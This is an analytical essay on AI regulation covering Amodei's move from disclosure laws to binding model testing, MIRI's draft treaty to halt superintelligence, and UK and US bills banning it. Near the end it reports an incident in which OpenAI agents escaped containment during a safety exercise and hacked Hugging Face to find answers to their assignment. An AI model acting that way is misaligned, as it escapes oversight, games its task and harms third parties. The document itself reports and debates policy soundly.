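In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why Anthropic had started with disclosure. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, the company could see that AI might one day help produce biological weapons that threatened millions of people, and that AI might misbehave on its own in ways that, in extreme cases, threatened humanity. But the company didn't know what form these dangers would take, or how best to test for and reduce them.

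A detailed law written at that point might have forced companies to do a lot of useless work and still missed the worst dangers. If companies instead had to reveal their safety procedures, test results and accidents, scientists and the public could watch the risks develop. Legislators could then use that evidence to write narrower and better laws.

Amodei based this partly on Anthropic's experience with its responsible scaling policy. He thought a company that gave itself a rigid list of requirements for future models would very likely spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that hardly mattered, and then discover that the list left out some of the biggest risks. Such a list would be harder to correct if it were written into law, because a legislature can't rewrite a law as easily as a company can rewrite its own policy.

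In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that January, Amodei had given further reasons for caution. Regulation imposes costs on companies that don't believe in the danger, and he acknowledged that they might be right. Rules that turned out to be "safety theater" would make later safety laws look silly. He also favoured disclosure because an honest search for evidence might show that a danger wasn't there.

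The case for asking for information first is a better defence of a small request than the claim that nothing larger could pass, because it would hold even in a legislature willing to pass anything. Someone frightened of AI can also make it sincerely. If a badly aimed law gives little protection and makes a well-aimed one harder to pass, asking for information first may reduce the danger more than a larger request would.

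A made-up example shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a strict law would cut the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points if it targeted the right danger, and would have no effect on it otherwise. A law written now would have a 30% chance of targeting the right danger. A law written in two years, with the help of disclosures, would have an 80% chance, but the delay would reduce the 5-point benefit to 4 points.

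- Strict law now: 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points
- Disclosure now, strict law in two years: 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points, if the second law passes

Waiting is better if the second law has more than a 47% chance of passing, since 0.47 × 3.2 is about 1.5. But if AI is advancing so fast that the delay removes 3 of the 5 points, waiting gives at most 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points, and it is better only if the second law has more than a 94% chance of passing.

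Amodei's forecasts put him closer to the second case. In a January essay, he wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields might be only a year or two away, though its effects on society could take a few years longer. Yet in the same essay he expected legislators to aim their laws better "over the coming years". By June he was worried that governments were at least a year behind.

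People who want no law at all can also use this argument. A Lawfare commentary on the January essay argued that many state and federal proposals treated AI as a static technology, and urged legislators to match Amodei's humility. Someone who thinks AI is always changing too fast to regulate can ask for more information indefinitely.

### How much evidence the laws supplied

Amodei said in June that the risks were "clearly here". California's SB 53 had then been in force for about five months, and the state's first official summary of incidents was not due until 2027. New York's law had not taken effect, and the governor of Illinois had not yet signed SB 315.

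Amodei thought the most telling evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models, which had shown that frontier AI posed serious risks to cybersecurity. Dougherty recounts that the company had said the model was too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public. Amodei did not cite any incident report filed under SB 53.

Disclosure may have helped to change the debate, but mostly through what a company chose to reveal, so the laws had hardly been tested as a source of evidence before Amodei decided it was time to go further. They can still be useful, because a less forthcoming company might have kept quiet about a similar model.

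The incident reports may also be a poor source of early warnings. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require that harm has already occurred, for example that a model has escaped control and someone has died or been injured. Only the clause on deceptive models covers a near miss. The published risk assessments may be more useful, although companies can remove trade secrets and security details from them. The public will not see the individual incident reports or the summaries of risks from internal use, because all three states exempt them from their public records laws.

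### Two essays, five months apart

In January, Amodei argued that the most constructive course was to "advocate for limited rules while we learn" whether evidence supported stronger ones. He criticised "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and complained that some of the least sensible people in the debate in 2023 and 2024 had called for extreme actions without enough evidence. He thought that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped, and he saw no way to persuade them not to. He preferred to deny those countries advanced chips, which might give democracies a lead of a few years in which to build AI more carefully.

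Reviewers liked the essay's moderation, with reservations. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought the essay worth reading more for its remedies than for its warnings. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, had mixed feelings but found it entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before.

The June essay asks for much more. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June that Amodei wanted binding regulation because existing transparency laws were not enough. His model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety in the US. He proposed that:

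- A qualified third party must test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
- The government may block or reverse the release of a model if the tests show an unacceptable risk from one of these dangers, with protections against political favouritism.
- Developers must meet strong security standards and promptly report incidents.

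Amodei's proposal goes further than the Illinois law, under which an auditor only checks whether a company has done what it promised. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped to shape SB 315, pointed out that a company could follow its framework perfectly and still release something risky. Amodei's testers would measure how dangerous a model is, and the government could act on the result. His proposal applies to one model at a time and wouldn't slow the field down, though by the autumn he was calling for a slowdown too.

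### Uncertainty or infeasibility?

In June, Amodei wrote that transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on AI's effects on jobs were "not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". A few paragraphs later he wrote that Anthropic had "concluded that the right approach at that time was transparency". These are different reasons for the same request. Disclosure was advocates' first choice if they didn't know which stricter law would work, but they wanted more than they asked for if they only thought nothing stricter could pass.

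Both reasons can be true at once. A person can want stronger protection, not know how to design it and expect a refusal anyway. Amodei wrote that the right policies would have been hard to design "even if there had been the will to act". But the two reasons imply different answers about whether Anthropic would have welcomed a law with mandatory tests and a ban on unsafe releases in 2024, if a legislature had been willing to pass one.

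California came close to running this experiment with SB 1047, which had both features and passed both houses. In the June essay, Amodei recalled that he had "mixed feelings" about the bill because good rules are difficult to write in advance. Anthropic eventually came to favour it, so he wasn't simply opposed, but his hesitation came from doubts about the rules themselves and not just about whether they could pass.

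The politics of 2025 give more support to the view that stricter rules were infeasible. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, California dropped the audits from SB 53, and New York cut its fines. In Washington, even disclosure rules were in doubt. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* describes a June 2025 essay in which Amodei asked Congress for transparency rules instead of a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation. Advocates of mandatory testing had good reason to think Congress would refuse it.

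In a January 2026 essay, however, Amodei had played down the influence of politics. He wrote in a footnote that Anthropic had advocated the same cautious, evidence-based approach whether or not worrying about AI was popular. He also wrote that advocates should be pragmatic about opposition, but a reader could still have concluded that he considered disclosure the right amount of regulation for the time being, rather than less than he wanted.

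This matters for Leahy and Alfour's 2023 complaint that advocates hide how much they want behind requests that seem achievable. Anthropic hid nothing if the reason was uncertainty, but if it was infeasibility, legislators would have found it useful to hear "not enough" while they were writing SB 53. The phrase doesn't show that Amodei held this view in 2025, since he may have reached it only after Mythos. He also wrote it about "many safety advocates", who may not all have had the same reason.

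He was more open about slowing AI development. Legislators who heard his remarks at the World Economic Forum that January knew that he would prefer slower development and why he wasn't asking for it.

### Had Amodei named his conditions in advance?

Advocates who plan to ask for more once there is stronger evidence can say beforehand what evidence would be enough. Amodei did this in outline. In January he thought there was a decent chance that much stronger action would become necessary. He said this would require stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" and enough detail about the danger to write rules that might work. If truly strong evidence emerged, he thought the rules should be "proportionately strong". Five months later he said that this evidence now existed and asked for stronger rules. This counts against the idea that waiting for evidence was just an excuse for asking for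 little.

But Amodei's conditions were vague. He did not name a test result that would meet them or say what he would then ask for, and he left himself to judge whether they had been met. He could have waited another two years without contradicting himself. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy had been more specific, tying particular safeguards to stated danger levels.

His most specific prediction was about biology, where he thought the time for a targeted law "may be approaching soon". He had written less about cyberattacks because they were much less likely to kill people and might be easier to defend against. Then he changed his request because of a model that was dangerous mainly for cybersecurity. His mistake about which danger would come first is quite good evidence for his claim that nobody knew what form the danger would take. A law written in January to address his main worry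 might have missed the risk that became obvious by June.

But the June proposal also covers biological weapons and loss of control, without waiting for evidence in those areas. Amodei wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". A critic can ask why a law covering dangers that hadn't yet arrived was sensible in 2026 if a similar law was premature in 2024. Amodei's best answer is that dangerous capabilities had become much easier to recognise and test for, but he doesn't say which tests for loss of control companies could use in 2026 but not in 2024.

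He was equally vague about the next step. He wrote that governments may need "more aggressive regulatory measures" if AI comes to resemble nuclear weapons material more than aircraft and threatens humanity rather than public safety. He gave severe biological risks as an example, but did not describe the measures.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

The June proposal is easier to attack as regulatory capture than the disclosure laws were. Mandatory testing costs money, and a company that already tests its models thoroughly has less to change than a rival that doesn't. Anthropic had held back Mythos voluntarily, so a power to block releases would hold its competitors to a restraint it had already accepted. Amodei also wanted tighter controls on selling chips to China, where some of those competitors are.

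There are reasonable replies. A government that can block dangerous models is most likely to use that power on the most capable ones, including Anthropic's. The compute threshold would spare companies that don't train very large models, and the state laws Anthropic supported put their main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. In the same essay, Amodei suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" could help pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, and such taxes would not obviously enrich an AI company.

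None of this rules out a commercial motive, because a rule can cost a company money and still cost its rivals more. A safety-minded company would also want its rivals to take the same precautions, whether or not it profited. Anthropic's earlier request is better evidence of its motive. If the company had mainly wanted to burden its competitors, it could have pushed for the much stricter SB 1047 in 2024, but Amodei was lukewarm about the bill.

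People who want a halt can also criticize Amodei. His complaint about "extreme actions" makes their proposals sound unreasonable, much as Leahy and Alfour accused him of doing in 2023, yet in the same essay he warns that AI could exterminate humanity. He can answer that he considers extermination possible but not probable, and wants the strength of a rule to match the evidence. That won't reassure people who expect the first clear evidence to be the catastrophe itself.

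## MIRI's draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence

In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable anywhere in the world, possibly for decades. The treaty is meant to bind authoritarian countries too. Amodei dismissed a halt to AI in January 2026 because he thought those countries would not join one.

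The draft spells out the remedy proposed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky and Soares published that September. The book's website has a similar text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose authors admit that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

Unlike SB 1047 and the state disclosure laws, the treaty opens with a warning of extinction. In the preamble, the parties declare their alarm that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people".

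### Why national laws would not be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone, anywhere, builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. If they are right, a law that restrains most developers doesn't remove the danger, because a single developer it misses can still kill everyone. A voluntary commitment has the same flaw, and it restrains only developers who were already cautious.

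Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let others continue, they say the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They think making superintelligence safe could take decades.

They also reject the kind of regulator that Altman and Amodei proposed, which would test models and block the dangerous ones. A regulator can do this only if it can tell which models are dangerous. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align a superintelligence, meaning how to make it reliably pursue the goals people intend. Nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, either. Scher (2025), in the August talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compared AI development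 to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver knows that the edge is getting closer but not where it is, and so should brake early.

Stopping early is also more practical, because governments can more easily control the few who can train a dangerous model than everyone who runs a copy of it once it exists.

Someone could accept that one reckless developer might kill everyone and still think a competent regulator could recognise a safe design. They would also want a worldwide treaty, but one that licensed advanced AI instead of halting it.

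### How the treaty would work

The United States and China would at first be the only members of an Executive Council, which would govern the treaty by consensus. A technical body would run the monitoring and update the detailed rules. In an emergency, its director could immediately change the compute limits for thirty days, but either council member could veto the body's actions. Other countries would join the treaty, and the council could make some of them council members.

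The treaty defines superintelligence as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a model for that, so the rules apply to the amount of computation used in training:

| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer submits its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
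| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

The upper limit of 10²⁴ is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times as much computation, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by the middle of that year. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty gives GPT-4 as the first model to pass 10²⁵, so the treaty would stop companies from training GPT-4 again. The 2023 pause letter would have stopped them only from training models more powerful than GPT-4. California's disclosure law applies only above 10²⁶.

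Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need, and because algorithms would improve before the treaty took effect. They call their numbers best guesses that need further study.

Inspectors can't count the operations in a data centre they don't know about, so the treaty also controls chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and bring it into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Running continuously, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners would keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely. Large data centres could stay where they were.

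New chips should be easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher thinks about three factories produce all the processors, so inspectors could record everything that leaves. Countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment for making them.

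Inspectors at the monitored facilities would have to tell whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one. They could do this partly by slowing the connections between groups of chips. A large training run needs the groups to exchange a lot of data after every step, while a finished model can run on each group separately, so slow connections would hamper training with little effect on ordinary use. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power consumption and repeat a sample of the declared work to check that the results matched. If all this failed to show what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Scher described the technology as early-stage, partly because a government that owns the chips might tamper with monitoring tools built into them.

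A country that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days and ask the council for an inspection at 24 hours' notice. Penalties would normally start with sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans. As a last resort, a country with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project by hacking, or seize its chips, or destroy them by military force. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, stop once the threat had ended and take no territory. As in Yudkowsky's 2023 article, countries that had never signed could also be targets.

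The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt when alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree on which methods would work for superintelligence, and governments can prevent misuse. They would also want a cautious, globally monitored project to build it. They leave the exact conditions open. Because the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could prolong the halt by refusing to relax the limits. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters.

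### Why the treaty restricts research

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed compute limit becomes weaker every year. Scher and colleagues relied on an estimate that the computation needed falls to a third each year. The estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is higher, at about a sixfold improvement a year. Suppose that the treaty froze the limit at 10²⁴ operations but let research continue at that rate:

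| Years after the treaty starts | What the largest legal run would have required at the start |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁴ operations |
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 36 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 216 × 10²⁴ |

After two years, a company could legally train a model that would at first have taken 36 times the limit. To keep the rule as strict as it was at the start, the technical body would have to cut the limit to about 2.8 × 10²² operations. Efficiency would have improved a hundredfold after about two years and seven months, or just over four years at the threefold rate. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could then do in a week what would have taken it two years at the start. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it is possible.

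The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a faster estimate, a possible sixtyfold gain each year, but a commenter objected that a few unusually wasteful models, such as Grok 3, accounted for most of the result.

Compute has also become a poorer guide to capability because training methods have changed. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the first phase of training used to account for 90% to 99% of total compute, but developers now also rely on methods that the rules often leave out, such as training on data generated by another model. MIRI's limits count only computation that changes a model's parameters, so they wouldn't count the compute used to generate that data.

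However, the sixfold rate comes from years when companies were also buying many more chips, and researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that spending on compute contributes to better algorithms. A strict compute limit would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress even if research stayed legal, and the limit would probably weaken more slowly than the table shows. AI systems that do research themselves could push the rate back up, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns.

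The treaty would ban or monitor research into more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research, or help with it abroad. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to keep the compute limit effective. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to check periodically what jobs they hold and to interview many of them.

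### What people could keep using

People could keep using the AI models that existed when the treaty took effect. Companies could still build products on them, and researchers could develop specialised systems for diagnosing disease, discovering drugs or driving cars. Scher and colleagues say the treaty would sacrifice or risk the benefits of more capable AI, the American lead in AI, some commercial and military secrets that inspectors might leak, and a good deal of money in the technology industry and financial markets.

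They could promise to preserve existing models because they thought no 2025 model was dangerous enough to need controls on its use. That promise gets harder to keep with each new generation. Within months of the draft, Anthropic was holding back Claude Mythos Preview. If models can do the banned research, inspectors have to check what people ask models to do as well as what people train. Scher had warned of this in his talk and called it a much harder problem than keeping track of a few thousand people.

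### Arms control and wartime alliances

Nearly every article of the treaty comes with a precedent:

- In 1922 the naval powers agreed to limits on warships that forced them to scrap dozens of large ones, which resembles a compute limit below what companies already use.
- A 1974 treaty capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one country demand an inspection of another.
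- The International Atomic Energy Agency watches nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras.
- An American law of 1946 made some nuclear research secret from the moment anyone thought of it.

Scher and colleagues take these examples as evidence that countries can agree to such measures, not that the measures would stop superintelligence. Scher's talk also covered how AI differs from these cases. Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies build AI, and the improvements that make AI dangerous also make it useful. Most governments already considered chemical and nuclear weapons dangerous when they restricted them. The market for CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was worth about $10 billion when countries agreed to ban them, while Nvidia alone had a stock market value of $4 trillion in 2025. A yearly market and a company's value aren't directly comparable, but the AI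 industry has far more to lose.

Treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons let the countries that already had them keep them, whereas MIRI's treaty would forbid superintelligence to everyone, including the two countries in charge. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) therefore compares the treaty instead to military alliances between rivals who face a common enemy. Britain and the Soviet Union fought together against Germany, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. Such alliances can also justify enormous expense. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its yearly output, and MIRI expects a halt to cost far less.

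The comparison explains why the United States and China might cooperate without trusting each other. The main difficulty is that Churchill could see Germany was dangerous because it had already bombed London, while governments would have to join MIRI's coalition because of an argument about superintelligence, which does not exist yet. MIRI acknowledges in its essay that critics may not find the threat clear, external or possible to defeat, and answers that it should become clearer with time.

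### A treaty without political will

Scher and colleagues admit that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign. They expect that leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, and they want a text ready in case that happens. In the version published in conference proceedings the following July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still believed the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, and still found no political will for it.

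In the meantime they propose moving in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips and sharing some information. They would then notify each other of large training runs, test ways of verifying limits, and only later negotiate the ban. On LessWrong, eva b describes a complementary plan in which middle powers use trade restrictions to press the larger ones into joining.

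The treaty's first stages are close to the disclosure rules that critics take as a sign of insincerity. MIRI is hard to accuse of insincerity because it publishes the complete treaty alongside the first steps, as Collman recommended in 2023. The worry about sounding extreme applies much more to MIRI. Scher told his audience that many people would find his ideas "very crazy", and defended a ban on AI research as "only a little crazy".

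### Would countries cheat?

The book's website answers this objection in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* It argues that a government that understood the danger would not want to cheat, because cheating would kill its own people. North Korea built nuclear weapons in defiance of the world but, on this argument, has not used them because its leaders don't want to die either.

The treaty relies on access to AI chips to influence governments that don't see the danger. MIRI's governance team argues on LessWrong that a country outside the coalition would have trouble replacing its AI chips as they wore out, and that members could offer it access to their data centres if it joined. Such a country would need many years of research to make up for the missing chips.

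Secret projects inside the coalition are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. At the speeds they assume, 1,000 hidden H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. A run a hundred times larger, still not enormous by 2026 standards, would take more than three years. Small hidden clusters are therefore tolerable as long as algorithms don't improve much. Limiting that improvement depends on the research ban, which Scher considers one of the weakest parts of the plan because it is so hard to verify.

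The council's voting rule makes this worse. Inspections of suspected sites need its consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Each would still have its own spies, and inspectors at the other's declared data centres. But if one country's spies found a secret project in the other, the council might not approve an inspection, and the country that found it would have to choose between tolerating the project and acting alone.

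### Could enforcement start a war?

The treaty explicitly allows that country to use force. Scher and colleagues reply that a government which feared superintelligence might attack a foreign data centre anyway, and that a treaty gives it other options to try first. They state the threat openly so that no country ends up in a war by misjudging what others will tolerate. Yudkowsky gave the same reason in 2023. They cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as evidence that countries already act this way.

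Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An attack on a Chinese or American data centre would be far more dangerous, and the precedents give little guidance on how it would end. The treaty would forbid retaliation for a justified attack, but a government that believed it had done nothing wrong might not consider itself bound. Enforcement against small countries looks credible, if harsh. Between the two founders, the United States and China, enforcement depends on a threat that neither may want to carry out, as in nuclear deterrence.

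Someone who is certain that superintelligence would kill everyone should accept even a war to prevent it, because a war would probably leave survivors. The book says that saving the human race could justify war if a country refused to stop.

### Surveillance and banned research

Under the treaty, governments would track researchers' jobs, read companies' training data and punish people for publishing certain ideas. MIRI's team wants researchers to know that they risk arrest even if they move to a country outside the treaty. These powers could outlast their purpose or be extended to other subjects. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad.

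American courts might not allow all of this. Scher noted that after more than 70 years it is still unclear whether the 1946 nuclear secrecy law is constitutional, because the government dropped the main case against a publisher before a higher court could rule. The government also once restricted the publication of encryption software, and the case over those restrictions also ended without a binding precedent.

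Scher and colleagues reply that the rules would be narrow, that outside checks could limit abuse, and that the alternative is worse. Without a treaty, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence and could use it to rule permanently. That last argument assumes the superintelligence would obey its owners, and MIRI thinks present methods are unlikely to produce one that does. The argument works best against critics who are more optimistic than MIRI about alignment, because they have to explain what would stop those few people. It doesn't answer critics who think superintelligence is a long way off, since they would expect decades of surveillance with no benefit.

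### Delayed benefits

A halt lasting decades would also delay any cures and economic growth that more capable AI could bring, and some people who might have lived would die. The treaty's exceptions for medical AI partly address this objection, but they would not replace a general-purpose system that could do the work of many scientists, which the treaty forbids.

Scher and colleagues answer that leaders could shorten the halt if alignment turned out to be easy. They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but think governments should prepare for longer because nobody knows how hard alignment is. The delay is easiest to justify if superintelligence would otherwise kill the people waiting for its benefits. It is harder to justify if superintelligence would probably go well, because waiting would then deprive people of benefits they would probably have received.

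### At 10% instead of 90%

Not all sympathetic readers share the book's certainty. One LessWrong reviewer, in *Book Review*, agreed with its main claim after adding "probably" before "dies". Scher and colleagues argue that their treaty is justified even if the chance of extinction is only 10%. They point out that governments impose strict rules on nuclear plants to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

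Some invented numbers illustrate how strong the remaining case for the treaty is. Suppose the treaty would remove 60% of the risk of extinction, and its harms, including war, repression and delayed benefits, are together as bad as a 3-percentage-point rise in that risk.

| Assumptions | Risk removed | Costs | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% risk | 54 points | 3 points | 51 points |
| 10% risk | 6 | 3 | 3 |
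| 10% risk, higher costs | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| 10% risk, and the treaty removes only 20% of it | 2 | 3 | −1 |

If the chance of extinction is 90%, the treaty is worth having on almost any estimate of its downsides. It can still be worth having at 10%, but that depends on the chance of war and how well the treaty would work, and nobody knows either.

Smaller measures also compare better with the treaty when the risk of extinction is 10% rather than 90%. Suppose a strict regulator would remove 40% of the risk, with drawbacks equivalent to half a point. At 10%, its net benefit would be 3.5 points, slightly more than the treaty's 3. At 90%, it would be 35.5 points, far less than the treaty's 51. Scher and colleagues would deny that a regulator could remove so much risk, because they think nobody can tell a safe superintelligence from an unsafe one. But someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%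 presumably expects developers to solve the alignment problem in most cases, and so has less reason to agree. A 10% risk is a good argument for drastic action, but to show that a halt is necessary, MIRI also needs its more pessimistic claim that nothing less would work.

The last row of the table may be the most realistic for governments that believe in a 10% risk. The book's supplement concedes that a country might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. But it argues that those aren't the real odds, and that a coalition of frightened powers could deter a reckless one. At 10%, though, the coalition's own members would face nearly the same temptation. They might still deter a small country, but would have much less hold over the United States or China if either decided to gamble.

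## Campaigns and bills to prohibit superintelligence

When MIRI published its draft treaty, it admitted that no government was ready to sign. Other campaigners called for a prohibition first and left the details of enforcement for later. Within a year, their proposal went from an open letter to bills before the British Parliament and the US Congress.

### A statement of 30 words

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead.

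The statement's paragraph of context describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It begins with the health and prosperity that AI tools may bring, then lists concerns such as economic obsolescence and lost freedoms, ending with "potential human extinction". People could sign because of the other concerns, without expecting anyone to die.

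The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000. They included Bengio, Hinton, eight Nobel laureates, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon also signed, as did Prince Harry (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Most of the signatories are not experts on AI, but it is hard to dismiss a proposal as a fringe view when both Rice and Bannon support it.

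Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, described the request in even milder terms. In a comment quoted in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, he wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. On this reading, the institute wants superintelligence to face roughly the same requirement as new drugs, which companies must show are safe before selling them. But the statement doesn't name a regulator or a test, whereas a drug company knows which regulator it has to satisfy and what kind of trial to run.

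A scientific consensus seemed far off. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, most respondents gave the worst long-run outcome at least a 5% chance. However, they were judging advanced AI in general, and a convincing safety method could change their answers.

A commenter on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quoted a poll in which 64% of respondents wanted no one to develop superhuman AI until it was proved safe. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

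The conditions let people sign the same text whether they see the prohibition as a delay, because they think researchers will make superintelligence safe within five years, or as permanent, because they think researchers never will.

### ControlAI and the British bill

In 2023, Eli Tyre found that policy advocates often talked to officials about biological weapons because an AI takeover sounded less credible. The nonprofit ControlAI instead briefs lawmakers on the risk of extinction from AI and asks them to support a ban on superintelligence.

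Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI drafted the British bill that Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. The bill would make developing superintelligence a crime, punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and would restrict its precursors. It would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

Sobel began by praising AI's "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity". He then described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command", and told MPs that "we need to take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. He thus presented a warning that might have sounded like science fiction as an argument about sovereignty, a familiar subject in Parliament.

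Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. The group included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service, and members of the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement.

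The 70 signers are only about one in twenty of the members of the two houses, and signing a letter is a weaker commitment than voting. But they supported a ban publicly, whereas elected officials mostly praised Soares and Yudkowsky's book in private or declined to comment when the two sought endorsements for it in 2025.

The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Pinsent Masons note that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without government support.

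In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published that month, Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argued that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Amodei took the opposite position in his January essay, arguing that stronger rules should depend on stronger evidence.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. The announcement cited an incident from that summer. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find answers to their assignment.

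Sanders did not soften the warning. "Scientists have been clear: AI is an existential threat to humanity," he said when he introduced the bill. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe its main provisions:

- Nobody may ever build or deploy superintelligence.
- Work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, stops at once. It resumes when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules.
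- After that, a company needs a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It must submit its plans before development and get approval before public release.
- Nobody may build a system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", such as the ability to deceive people, modify its own functions or help design biological weapons.
- The department works with the State Department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence.

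Individuals who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, compares this sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

The bill combines a prohibition with a pause and a power to block releases. Its compute threshold is ten times the limit in MIRI's treaty and a tenth of the one in California's disclosure law. GPT-4 exceeded the bill's threshold in 2023. The length of the pause would depend heavily on the president, who could shorten it by staffing the department quickly and approving weak rules, or prolong it by leaving some of the department's posts empty.

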